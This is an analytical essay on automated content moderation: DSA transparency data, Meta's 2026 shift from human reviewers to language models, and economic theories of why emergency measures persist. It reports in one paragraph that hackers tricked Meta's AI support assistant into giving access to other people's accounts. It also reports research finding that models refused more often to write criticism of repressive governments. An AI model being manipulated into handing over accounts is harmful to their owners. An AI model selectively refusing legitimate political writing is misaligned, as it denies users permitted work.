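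At first each company chose its own format for its transparency reports. Common templates took effect on 1 July 2025, and the first reports to use them covered July to December 2025 and were due in late February 2026. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), for example, consists of 11 data files, including one for automated means and one for human resources. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) gives July 2025 as the date the rules were adopted, but also says companies had more than a year to adapt. Adoption in July 2025 would have left them less than a year before the February 2026 deadline, so July 2025 is more likely the date the templates took effect.

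### The latest figures for five platforms

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci checked the first harmonised reports of eight platforms against 630 million database entries from the same six months. The table combines their findings with later figures for TikTok and earlier ones for Facebook.

| Platform | Automated share in its own report | Fully automated in the database, Jul–Dec 2025 | Automated decisions that were wrong, by its own figures | Moderators |
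|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 81% of removals (Jan–Jun 2025) | none | 4% | shared with Instagram |
| Instagram | – | none | 3% | shared with Facebook |
| YouTube | – | – | 14% | 6,024 with no language assigned |
| TikTok | 94.1% of removals (Jan–Jun 2026) | 91% | 2.4% | 3,738 |
| X | – | almost none | 0.2% | total contradicts the breakdown |

A dash means the study gives no percentage. The error column is calculated from the precision each company reported for its automated systems in the second half of 2025. YouTube's 14% excludes advertising, which YouTube reported separately.

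The moderator counts are hard to compare. X listed more English-proficient moderators than total moderators. Meta described all its moderators as proficient in English. Some of those it counted for languages such as Spanish and Portuguese also work on posts from outside the EU.

The Facebook figure comes from Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU between January and June 2025, and software decided 19.3 million (81%) of those removals. Nearly half of the removals were spam, which Facebook automated years before the pandemic. Without spam, the automated share falls to 66%, and it varies widely depending on which rule was broken.

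| Rule (Facebook, EU, Jan–Jun 2025) | Removals | Automated share | Complaints that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Dangerous individuals and organizations | 511,000 | 71% | 41% |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 147,000 | 68% | 27% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
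| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% | 16% |
| All, including other rules | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% |

In 2020, Facebook said it removed hate speech automatically in only "some limited cases". In 2025, software decided about half of its hate speech removals in the EU, even though Meta had just cut back its scanning for less severe violations. People still made most of the decisions on bullying and threats.

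Complaints succeeded more often under the rules where software decided most removals. Software may make more of the mistakes that are easy to correct on review, such as taking a medical photograph for pornography. Reviewers may also find it easier to overturn a nudity decision than a hate speech decision, and the last column has the usual weaknesses of a reinstatement rate.

Software closed 105 million Facebook accounts in the EU in the same six months, 97% of all closures. By contrast, Meta reported that people review every notice of allegedly illegal content under the Act except duplicates, which get the same decision as the first notice.

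### TikTok

TikTok is the most automated of the five on the available figures. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. A person was involved in the other 6 million or so. In the previous six months, the automated share was 93.8%.

TikTok had 6,287 moderators for the EU at the end of 2023 and 6,354 in the first half of 2024, according to Euronews (2024). None covered Maltese or Irish, and six covered Estonian. By early 2026 it had 3,738, which was 41% fewer than in early 2024 but 64 more than in the second half of 2025.

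Over the same period, TikTok's monthly users in the EU grew from 135.9 million in October 2023 (Mobile Marketing Reads, *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*) to 189 million by the first half of 2026. The number of users per moderator rose from about 22,000 to about 51,000.

### What the stated error rates mean

The harmonised reports give three measures of how well the software works. Precision is the share of removals that were correct. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking content that the software caught. Accuracy is the share of all the software's decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave posts up.

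YouTube reports an accuracy of 98.9%, a precision of 86% and a recall of 0.15% for user content. If all three figures describe the same sample, about 10,800 of every million items broke a rule. The software caught 16 of these and wrongly flagged two or three items that did not. Software that flagged nothing would have had almost the same accuracy.

Taken literally, the recall figure means YouTube's software misses more than 99% of violations. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for ads in the same period, so it may have defined recall differently for ads. Facebook's figures are less extreme, with accuracy that rounds to 100% but recall of only 52%.

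In its report on early 2025, Meta used a different measure, the automation overturn rate. This is the share of automated actions that Meta had reversed by a month after the reporting period ended. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta calls it only an approximate indicator of accuracy.

Meta also published rates for posts on Facebook by language, and they are much higher.

| Language | Automated removals later reversed |
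|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| German | 18.5% |
| French | 15.7% |
| English | 10.7% |
| Estonian | 6.4% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% |

The overall rate of 4.1% is lower than the rate in any of the 24 official EU languages, so it must include a large amount of material that the language table leaves out. Closed accounts could explain the gap, because there are so many of them and Facebook restores fewer than 1% after a complaint. For an Italian user whose post is removed, the 23.1% rate for Italian is more informative than the overall rate.

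The low rate for Estonian may only mean that users complain less often or that few reviewers know the language.

Meta's figures also conflict with each other. Its harmonised report for the second half of 2025 puts the error rate of Instagram's automation at 3% (a precision of 97%). Meta had put the error rate for all Instagram removals worldwide at about 13% in the third quarter. If software made 80% of those removals and was wrong 3% of the time, reviewers would have to be wrong in about half of theirs to bring the total to 13%. More likely, the two figures come from different samples or different ways of judging a mistake, so the 3% is not proof that Instagram's software is more reliable than its reviewers.

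TikTok stated that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. At that rate, software would have wrongly removed about 2.5 million of the 112 million items that TikTok took down in the EU. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* shows that TikTok put back 8.4 million of the 175.3 million videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. That is 4.8%, twice the 2.4% error rate implied by TikTok's statement, but the worldwide figure covers more countries and includes removals that people decided.

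### When the reports and the database disagree

Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their 237 million database entries for the second half of 2025 as fully automated. A reader who used only the database would conclude that a person took part in every decision.

The gap between Facebook's report and its database entries likely comes from how Meta fills in the decision field. The gap was small when Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci counted partially and fully automated decisions together. Meta therefore seems to enter decisions in the database as "partially automated" when its report calls them automated.

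Suppose a reviewer removes one video and matching software then removes 499 copies. One platform could reasonably record the copies as fully automated decisions and another as partially automated. The first platform's fully automated share would be 99.8% and the second's would be zero, though both did the same thing. The researchers asked for clearer definitions of the three labels.

Platforms also differ in which decisions they send to the database. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative in the second half of 2025, but only about 170,000 of these appear in the database. Around 94% of YouTube's 51.9 million entries concern advertising, so any share of automated decisions calculated from them mostly reflects how YouTube checks ads rather than how it moderates videos and comments.

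X has the largest gap between its periodic report and its database entries. It reported taking 20.9 million actions on its own initiative, but none of the roughly 220,000 entries it sent to the database were for those actions. X recorded almost every entry as a person's decision about synthetic media, made on the day the user posted the content. Researchers consider this implausible, because people can't easily recognize deepfakes at that speed and scale. X's periodic report was one of the most complete of the eight, so the researchers suspect that separate teams prepare the two disclosures.

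TikTok's two figures for the automated share are the closest to each other, at 91% in the database and 93.8% in its report. But TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative, while the database has 169 million. Half of its entries took more than 17 days to reach the database, and on 36 days TikTok sent none. The median delay at X was 31 days.

The accuracy figures by language also remained inconsistent after harmonisation. Of these five platforms, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered seven, while TikTok and YouTube reported by country.

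### The 2024 elections as a test

The database should show whether a platform changes its moderation during a crisis. Researchers tested this with the European Parliament elections of 6 to 9 June 2024, for which several platforms said they had prepared special measures.

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion entries that eight platforms submitted for March to October 2024. They found no meaningful change in the number of decisions or the time from posting to decision across three periods, which were before the vote, between the vote and the election of the Commission's president on 18 July, and afterwards.

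They then looked for sudden peaks that might reveal a short campaign against election content, but could link only one to the elections. On 11 September, LinkedIn acted against comments containing election misinformation posted about 45 days earlier, and people made nearly all of those decisions. The link was visible because LinkedIn chose a specific category for these comments. For most other peaks, the entries were too vague to show what had happened.

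The platforms may have changed little, or the database may not have recorded what they did, since measures that prevent harmful posts from spreading do not necessarily produce a statement of reasons. The researchers could not tell which was true, so the result is weak evidence that moderation stayed the same.

In YouTube's entries, the automated share can depend heavily on a single event. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, an earlier version of the study by Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), examined a peak on 21 July 2024, when YouTube restricted a large number of ads for certain kinds of business and software made every decision. In another peak on 30 September, over fraudulent ads, YouTube recorded all the decisions as manual. Someone comparing the two months could mistake the effect of these two waves of ads for a change in policy.

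Tessa and colleagues also checked whether the data had improved since the database opened. Two earlier studies had found problems in its first months. Kaushal and colleagues analysed ten days of entries from all platforms and found inconsistencies and breaches of the reporting rules. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed the first 100 days of entries from the eight largest social media platforms. They found that the platforms left out useful optional details and often contradicted their own reports.

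Tessa and colleagues compared those 100 days (353 million entries) with the last 100 days of their own study period (573 million). The average share of entries in a catch-all category called "scope of platform service" barely changed, from 43% to 41%. X still recorded 99% of its decisions as manual, with no delay. This pattern was one of the reasons the Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023.

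Some entries contained impossible dates. On 10 May 2024, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 decisions dated earlier than the posts they concerned. These were about 0.1% of its entries that day, but a researcher studying automation by selecting the fastest decisions would include all of them.

### What came before the database

The database's first entries date from 25 September 2023, three and a half years after the platforms sent their reviewers home, so it has no figures for 2019 or the spring of 2020. Facebook's 81% for early 2025 doesn't show whether the company kept its emergency arrangement throughout or went back to human review in 2021 and automated more decisions later.

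Heavy automation was in place by the time EU reporting began. According to Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, earlier studies found that Facebook, Instagram and X had already disclosed extensive use of fully automated moderation in their reports, although their database entries listed none. These companies therefore either changed before the EU series began or had worked this way for longer than their public reports revealed.

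TikTok published worldwide counts of automated removals before EU law required them. Sato's *TikTok removed 113 million videos in three months* reports that software made about 48 million of the 113 million video removals in the second quarter of 2022, or 42%. By the last quarter of 2025, the share was 87%. Much of the growth in TikTok's automated removals therefore came more than two years after March 2020.

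## Language models in place of human reviewers

When Facebook sent its reviewers home in 2020, it had no software that could do their job. A classifier could score a doubtful post, but a person still had to decide whether it broke the rules. By 2026 Meta was giving much of that work to large language models.

### From a score to a decision

When policy staff rewrite a rule, a classifier keeps scoring posts by the old version until engineers retrain it, because it doesn't use the rule's text. A platform can give a language model the written policy, the post and the conversation around it, and ask for a decision. When the rule changes, staff can give the model the new wording the same day. They can also ask it for reasons, which help an employee check the decision, although a model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer.

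In the example of the 2019 photograph with an insult to a religious group, a classifier might score the image at 0.7 and send it to a reviewer, who would decide whether the user was attacking the group or quoting the insult to condemn it. A platform can now ask a language model to decide this instead.

A language model can take over most human review without changing the kinds of figures that platforms published in 2020. Suppose a classifier decides 800 of every 1,000 posts and reviewers decide the other 200. If a language model takes over 180 of those, people decide only 20. The platform has not changed either classifier threshold, and if the model decides as the reviewers would have, the proactive rate and the count of content actioned stay the same.

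According to EMARKETER, Meta started in early 2025 by using language models to take posts out of the review queue when it was sure they broke no rule. A mistake at that step leaves a violating post up, but once a model can also remove posts, its mistakes can silence people who did nothing wrong.

Meta trains its models partly on human reviewers' past decisions. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting, mentions decisions made on appeal. Those may be better examples than first decisions because a reviewer looked again after someone objected, but they cover only the minority of cases that were appealed.

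A model can become more accurate than the people it learned from if their mistakes were random. Suppose hurried reviewers wrongly removed 10 of 100 nearly identical jokes. The model would learn from the other 90 decisions to leave such jokes up. If a misleading instruction had instead led reviewers to remove 90 of the jokes, the model would learn to remove them all.

### What Meta announced in March 2026

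Meta had been preparing the change for some months. In December 2025 it reported that language models had outperformed both its existing software and its reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities. It also said it would need less human review in areas that were easy to automate.

On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy the new systems across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors to enforce its rules. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names the outsourcing firm Accenture as one supplier of reviewers. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* notes that Meta employed thousands of contract reviewers but did not say how many would lose their work.

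Meta said it would deploy the systems only once it had seen them "consistently perform better than our current methods of content enforcement". Meta decides for itself when a system has met this condition, and it did not say how large the advantage must be or how long it must last. The standard can also fall if a platform cuts its review teams before the models are ready, because the remaining reviewers have less time for each post and the models then have to outperform weaker human review.

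Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says experts will continue to write the policies and to design, train and evaluate the AI systems. It also says people will have a "key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. It does not promise that a person will decide every such appeal.

Meta supported the plan with results from early tests.

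| Task | Result Meta reported | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping scammers who trick people into giving away login details | 5,000 attempts found per day | No review team had caught them |
| Detecting fake celebrity accounts | Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities | Reports before the change |
| Detecting adult sexual solicitation | Twice as many violations, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower | Review teams |
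| Detecting fraudulent shops and ads | 7% fewer views of ads with scams and other serious violations | Views before the change |

Most of these tasks involve fraud, where software has an advantage that doesn't depend on understanding language. Meta described an account takeover in which someone logged in from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looked harmless to a reviewer, but together they indicated a takeover. A joke about a religious group involves no similar series of actions to detect, so success against scammers is weak evidence that the models can judge such jokes.

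Meta also claimed in the announcement that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was about 80 languages. Coverage means only that the software can process a language, not that it makes equally good decisions in every language.

Meta said its Community Standards would not change as part of the shift, but on the same day it announced a separate rule change that allowed some posts about the QAnon conspiracy theory and Antifa to stay up unless they contained signs of a threat. Changes like this make it harder to attribute a later rise or fall in removals to the new software.

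### How much review the models already do

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the posts that Meta would otherwise have sent to human reviewers. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

Accounts of that report agree that Meta had automated half of this work by the time of the report, but they differ on when it reached that point. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025. heise online says only that it had already happened, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes it as the situation in June. If The Decoder's date is right, Meta had automated half of the work before it announced its condition in March.

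Hutchinson also expected AI to make virtually all decisions about posts and ads on Meta's apps, and his headline applies the 90% figure to staff. The other two accounts apply it only to review requests for certain kinds of content. The difference matters because some requests take longer than others. Suppose reviewers handle 900 easy requests that take 30 seconds each and 100 hard ones that take five minutes each. The easy requests take 450 minutes in total and the hard ones 500. If models take over all the easy requests, they handle 90% of the requests but save only 47% of the reviewers' time.

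People who spoke to the Financial Times said Meta's main aim was to save billions of dollars a year, which would help pay for its investments in AI. Meta disputed this and said it wanted better moderation. Meta could pursue both aims, but they would lead to different choices where a model is cheaper than a reviewer and no more accurate. Meta's stated condition would rule out replacing the reviewer in that case. Most of the first people to lose their jobs were contractors, in some cases because Meta did not renew their employers' contracts.

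The company also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini, which it had used for moderation, to its own model, Muse Spark. Two models can apply the same policy differently, so test results for one do not necessarily hold for the other.

### The claim of fewer mistakes

Meta's main evidence is its claim that, on average, its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and find 10% more violations. The figures appeared in the Financial Times in June, and a spokesman repeated them in July. In November Meta gave the Guardian the same figures as the result of its "latest tests", so either new tests produced exactly the same averages or Meta was citing old results.

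"Mistakes" in this claim could mean only wrong removals or could also include missed violations. The table applies both readings to an invented sample with 1,200 violations. Reviewers find 900 of them and also remove 100 harmless posts, which matches Meta's estimate that about one removal in ten is wrong.

| | Reviewers | Models, if "mistakes" means only wrong removals | Models, if "mistakes" also includes missed violations |
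|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 900 | 990 | 990 |
| Violations missed | 300 | 210 | 210 |
| Wrong removals | 100 | 87 | 138 |
| Mistakes as defined | 100 or 400 | 87 | 348 |

On the first reading, the models are better in both respects, and the share of removals that are wrong falls from 10% to about 8%. On the second, wrong removals rise by 38% even though total mistakes fall by 13%. The first reading is more likely, because Meta usually means wrong removals by "mistakes". Separate figures for the two kinds of error would show which reading is correct.

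Meta's statement also leaves out how many posts it tested, which rules and languages they covered, and whether the model was Gemini or Muse Spark. It does not describe the reviewers either. A contractor with half a minute for each post will make more mistakes than a specialist with ten minutes, so the models could be more accurate than the contractor but less accurate than the specialist.

The scores also depend heavily on who decided the correct answers. If Meta took them from reviewers' earlier decisions, a model trained on similar decisions would have an advantage, because it would have learned the same habits. For example, if reviewers consistently misread a regional expression as a threat, the model would be marked correct for repeating their mistake, while a reviewer who understood the expression would be marked wrong.

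The models' performance seems to vary between rules. In the early result for sexual solicitation, their mistake rate was more than 60% lower than the reviewers'. If the later average of 13% includes that task, the models must have done worse than average on other tasks, and may have done worse than people on some.

Meta's general error figures only weakly support its claim. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, as language models took over more of the work, the share of removals that were wrong fell by several percentage points on Instagram but by only about one on Facebook. Those shares also cover decisions by people and older software, and Meta was trying to reduce mistakes in other ways too.

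### What employees and users describe

In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the push to replace reviewers had been a "mess". They said the systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that broke no rule, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder to reach someone who could fix a mistake, even for users who knew people at the company.

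Employees had made similar complaints to the Financial Times in June, saying that models were removing harmless posts or quietly hiding them, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of how well the models worked. Meta rejected the criticism.

These employees spoke anonymously, and some may have feared for their own jobs. They saw the problems that reached them, not a random sample of decisions, so their accounts cannot show whether models make more mistakes than reviewers did. The accounts are better evidence of what happens after a mistake, because employees know whether the team that used to correct mistakes still exists.

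Meta's average and the employees' complaint about other languages could both be true of the same system. For example, a test might include 900 posts in English and 100 in another language, and reviewers might misjudge 10% of each group.

| | Posts | Reviewers' mistakes | Models' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 90 | 72 |
| Other language | 100 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 87 |

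The models make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in the smaller language. Reversal rates for Meta's earlier software already varied widely across the EU's languages, so a single average is not enough to answer the complaint.

Users have complained mostly about lost accounts. In July the New York Times described the case of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) recounts that in March Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. Another user, Athenia Rodney, lost a community group's accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She got them back only when the Times intervened. More than 60,000 people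 signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

A Meta spokesman replied that the company's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, the bans are not evidence against the language models, but the users had also complained about their appeals, which his answer did not cover. The Next Web describes Hanson's appeal as automated and says Meta announced in March that AI would handle appeals against bans. But the announcement said people would keep a key role in those appeals. How Meta handled Hanson's appeal is therefore evidence of whether it kept that promise, whichever tool banned her.

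Outside groups' counts of takedowns need similar care. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025. For the first half of 2026, some reports give 657 for Meta alone, while another gives 514 for Meta, which would make 657 the total for all platforms. Even the lower figure is more than twice the full-year count for 2025. But the group records only the cases it hears about, and it will hear about more as it becomes better known. Some of the takedowns may also have been correct, and the counts do not show whether a language model was responsible.

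### The wider staff cuts

Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* summarizes an August 2026 Reuters investigation into Meta's Project OT (Organization Transformation). Executives considered shrinking some teams by as much as 60% and having AI do much of those teams' daily work. Meta laid off about 10% of its staff, roughly 8,000 people, on 20 May, but Zuckerberg had called off planning for a second round the night before.

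The AI agents had not performed as the plan assumed. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, they helped raise the number of code changes to Meta's internal systems by 220% in a year, but changes that reached users rose by only 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%. In July Zuckerberg told staff that the agents had not improved as quickly as he had expected.

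None of this measures moderation, because writing code is a different task from judging posts, and Meta said the plan excluded several major units, which it did not name. The investigation shows that Meta planned large cuts on the expectation that AI would improve, whereas Meta's condition for moderation requires the improvement to come first. It does not show that Meta broke that condition.

A failure in customer support showed another risk of moving quickly. The March announcement had also introduced an AI assistant that could reset passwords, report problematic posts and explain why Meta had removed something. Within months, hackers tricked Meta's AI support software into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Hutchinson puts the number of accounts at about 20,000, and The Next Web at 34,000. Hackers can use a stolen account to post material that gets its real owner banned,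 even if the moderation software classifies every post correctly.

### Checks from outside Meta

The Oversight Board's four co-chairs responded within days of the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrong removals, better explanations for users, better moderation in languages that Meta had served poorly, and less exposure to disturbing material for reviewers. But they warned that the models still struggled with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and might not adapt quickly enough in a crisis.

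They asked Meta to publish its test results, including those from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They wanted the results to show how the models performed in different cultures and conflict zones. They also asked for regular audits of real decisions, so that people could correct the models by retraining them. The 13% and 10% averages that Meta released later do not show performance by culture or conflict zone.

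In July the Oversight Board published research on language models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the models refused requests to write political criticism more than twice as often when the subject was a repressive government as when it was a more democratic one. The research tested writing, and a model that refuses to write a sentence might still correctly leave it up when a user posts it. Moderators can still check for the same tendency, which could lead a model to remove criticism of the governments whose citizens have the fewest other places to publish it.

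A direct comparison would start with a random sample of posts from many languages. The sample would have to include posts that nobody had flagged, or the test would miss violations that both the models and the reviewers overlook. Models and reviewers would judge the same posts under the same rules, and specialists who spoke each language would decide the correct answers without knowing who had made which decision. The results would list wrong removals and missed violations separately for each language.

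### The reasons companies give

TikTok has also reduced its number of human moderators, but the totals in its EU filings don't show how much of their work went to language models, to older classifiers and to staff elsewhere.

In its March announcement, Meta justifies the change by citing accuracy, speed, language coverage and the fight against scams. It does not mention the pandemic. In 2020, by contrast, the company's stated reason was that its reviewers could not safely do the work.

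That older reason has not entirely disappeared. Meta's first example of work better suited to technology was the repetitive review of graphic content, which it had not wanted contractors to look at from home during the pandemic. In Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023), Julie Inman Grant, Australia's online safety regulator, recalled Meta telling her agency during the pandemic that it was using AI in place of those contractors, but that the AI was "still very imperfect" and people had to stay involved. By 2023, she said, Meta was relying entirely on AI in some cases.

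## Why an emergency arrangement can outlast the emergency

Facebook turned to software in March 2020 because its reviewers could not safely work in offices. That reason disappeared long ago, but an arrangement can outlast the reason for it. Economists and historians have studied this mostly in governments, which have kept taxes, agencies and powers that officials introduced as temporary during wars and depressions.

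### British spending after two wars

British government spending rose from 9% of gross national product in 1890 to 37% in 1955. In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), Peacock and Wiseman found that most of the rise came in jumps. Spending peaked during each world war, fell afterwards, and settled well above its prewar level.

Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect. In quiet times, governments spend less than they would like, and often less than voters would like, because voters will tolerate only so much tax. A war makes people accept taxes they would earlier have refused, and they go on accepting them in peacetime. Peacock and Wiseman compared this to a saddle, which is harder to put on a horse than to keep there. War also draws attention to problems that people had overlooked, which they called the inspection effect. For example, bombing forced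 the state to take over from voluntary hospitals, which helped lead to the National Health Service.

To test whether the lasting costs of war explained the higher spending, Peacock and Wiseman subtracted debt interest, war pensions, compensation for war damage and defence in *War-Related and Defense Expenditures* (1961), a chapter of the same book. At 1900 prices, the remaining spending per person rose from £3.9 in 1910 to £5.1 in 1920, and from £9.7 in 1938 to £15.5 in 1950. But it also nearly doubled between 1920 and 1938, mostly in peacetime, so some of the rise across each war might have happened anyway. Peacock and Wiseman did not claim that upheavals always raise spending permanently.

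### Higgs's ratchet

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, applied a similar idea to government powers as well as budgets in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. Lanke (2014), in *Crisis and Leviathan by Robert Higgs*, quotes the five stages of what Higgs called the ratchet:

1. Precrisis normality, when government grows at its usual rate.
2. Expansion, when it grows quickly in response to the crisis.
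3. Maturity, when it stays close to its enlarged size.
4. Retrenchment, when it gives up part of what it gained.
5. Postcrisis normality, when ordinary growth resumes from a higher level.

The lasting effect of a crisis is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a government spends 100 and normally adds 2 a year. A crisis pushes spending up to 150, and five years after the crisis began, spending has fallen back to 120. That is 20 above its old level, but it would have reached 110 anyway, so the ratchet accounts for only 10 of the 20.

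*Infectious Diseases and Government Growth* (Goodman, Coyne and Devereaux, 2021) describes three ways crisis measures survive. Employees of a new agency want to keep their jobs and budget. Judges who uphold an emergency power create a precedent for later cases. And people get used to a measure that once seemed extreme. Higgs, in *Past Crises Have Ratcheted Up Leviathan. The COVID-19 Pandemic Will Too*, considers the change in people's beliefs more important than the agencies and practices.

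An emergency power can also lapse and return. The Independent Institute's *Coronacrisis and Leviathan* gives the example of the US government reviving First World War agencies during the Depression, often with charters copied almost word for word. On this reading, an organization may keep an ability it gained in one crisis without using it again until the next.

Goodman and colleagues apply the theory to epidemics. Fear of cholera, smallpox and tuberculosis helped to justify early zoning laws in American cities. The medical theory behind those laws was wrong, but the laws survived and became stricter, partly because they raised the value of existing homes. Goodman and colleagues concede that some zoning might have come about without disease. All of their historical cases are measures that had lasting effects, so the cases can't show how often emergency measures end.

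### What broader tests found

In *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, Durevall and Henrekson (2010) tested whether government spending ratchets upwards, using Swedish and British data going back to the early nineteenth century. If it does, its share of the economy should rise more in bad times than it falls in good times. They found some evidence of a short-run ratchet between the world wars and stronger evidence of uneven adjustment in Britain after 1948. But the British pattern came from rapid spending growth in good times, which does not fit a theory about crises. They concluded that the ratchet is not a general cause of government growth.

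Their test covers ordinary recessions and booms, so it is less direct evidence about rare shocks such as wars. They also found that very few earlier studies had tested the theory directly, and that those studies disagreed. A 1977 study by Diamond found no displacement effect, while Goff's 1998 study of American data from 1889 to 1995 found lasting effects, particularly after 1930.

*Crises and government* (2016) examined economic crises in 70 countries between 1966 and 2010. Most of the estimated effects on the size and powers of government were statistically insignificant over five and ten years. Inflation and currency crises were followed by less regulation over ten years. The insignificant results do not prove that crises had no effect, but they count against assuming that emergency measures normally last.

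### From governments to companies

Some of Higgs's mechanisms don't apply to a platform. Facebook doesn't need voters to accept a tax or a court to uphold its moderation methods, and it can change a threshold in a day. A new government agency also employs people who then defend it, whereas automation removes jobs. The people with most reason to oppose automation are therefore reviewers, most of whom work for contractors and have little influence over the platform, and even less once their contracts end.

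The inspection effect is among the mechanisms that carry over better, because the pandemic forced platforms to test their own software on a large scale. The results would not necessarily favour automation, however. YouTube reversed half of the removals that users appealed, and it brought reviewers back within months.

Another explanation that fits is that platforms can still use emergency methods after the emergency ends. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta again let software remove posts on weaker evidence. Because the change was temporary, it is better evidence that platforms reuse emergency methods than that they never stop using them.

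Unlike a government, a company also has an obvious reason to adopt a cheaper method without a crisis. If automation saved money, platforms should have chosen it before 2020. A ratchet can explain the change only if something held them back before then and stopped doing so afterwards.

### A model of switching costs

The cost of changing moderation systems could have kept the emergency arrangement in place after the emergency ended. Economists call such a lasting effect hysteresis, which *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1991) defines as "permanent effects of temporary shifts".

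Suppose human review costs a company 10 a year. Automation costs 7, plus 2 for the errors it makes, so it would save 1 a year. The changeover costs 5, and the company's managers look three years ahead. They would pay 5 to save 3, so they keep human review.

A crisis then forces the company to automate. When the crisis ends, the company has already paid the 5 and cannot get it back. Staying automated saves 1 a year, so the company keeps the software, even though neither the software nor the reviewers have become better or worse.

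To return to human review, the company would also have to pay to hire and train reviewers. If that costs 4, the company may keep automation even after it becomes more expensive than human review.

| Cost of errors a year | Automation in total | Company that still uses reviewers (10 a year) | Company that has already automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Automates, paying 5 to save 6 | Stays automated |
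| 2 | 9 | Keeps reviewers, since it would pay 5 to save 3 | Stays automated |
| 4 | 11 | Keeps reviewers | Stays automated, since it would pay 4 to save 3 |
| 5 | 12 | Keeps reviewers | Goes back, paying 4 to save 6 |

Whenever automation costs between about 8.3 and 11.3 a year in total, the company keeps whichever method it already has. Uncertainty adds to the delay, because managers who don't know whether errors will cost 1 or 5 next year have a reason to wait before paying for a change. Dixit shows that hysteresis is important even when a decision costs only a little to reverse.

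The result depends on how far ahead the managers look. If they look six years ahead, automation would save 6 for a cost of 5, so the company would switch without a crisis. It would also do so if better software were about to cut the cost of errors from 2 to 1. In both cases, the crisis only makes the switch happen sooner.

It is also unclear how difficult the changeover was for real platforms. They already had classifiers in 2020, and lowering a threshold takes little work. Most of the difficulty would have come from testing, extra appeals and the risk of angering users and advertisers. Going back was probably easy at first, because Facebook kept its contractors on full pay. This is consistent with most reviewers returning to work within months.

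By 2026 the model may not have been needed to explain Meta's use of automation. Savings on the scale that The Decoder reports for language models would repay almost any changeover cost, so Meta would have had a reason to automate even without the pandemic.

The example includes only errors that cost the company something. Suppose wrong removals cost users another 3 a year in lost income and audience. Automation then costs 12 in total, versus 10 for human review, but the company pays only 9 of the 12 and has no financial reason to return to human review.

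### Pressures to stay automated

After a crisis, other pressures can change the costs in the example. The table includes those that work against automation as well.

| Pressure | What it changes in the example | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Review contracts end | Going back costs more | Stay automated |
| More removals become normal | Human review costs more | Stay automated |
| Legal deadlines for removal | Human review costs more | Stay automated |
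| Harm to reviewers, and lawsuits | Human review costs more | Stay automated |
| Visible errors and creators' complaints | Errors cost more | Bring people back |
| Political pressure | One kind of error costs more | Either |
| Legal duties to involve people | Automation costs more | Bring people back |
| Software needs new examples | Errors grow if nobody reviews | Keep some reviewers |

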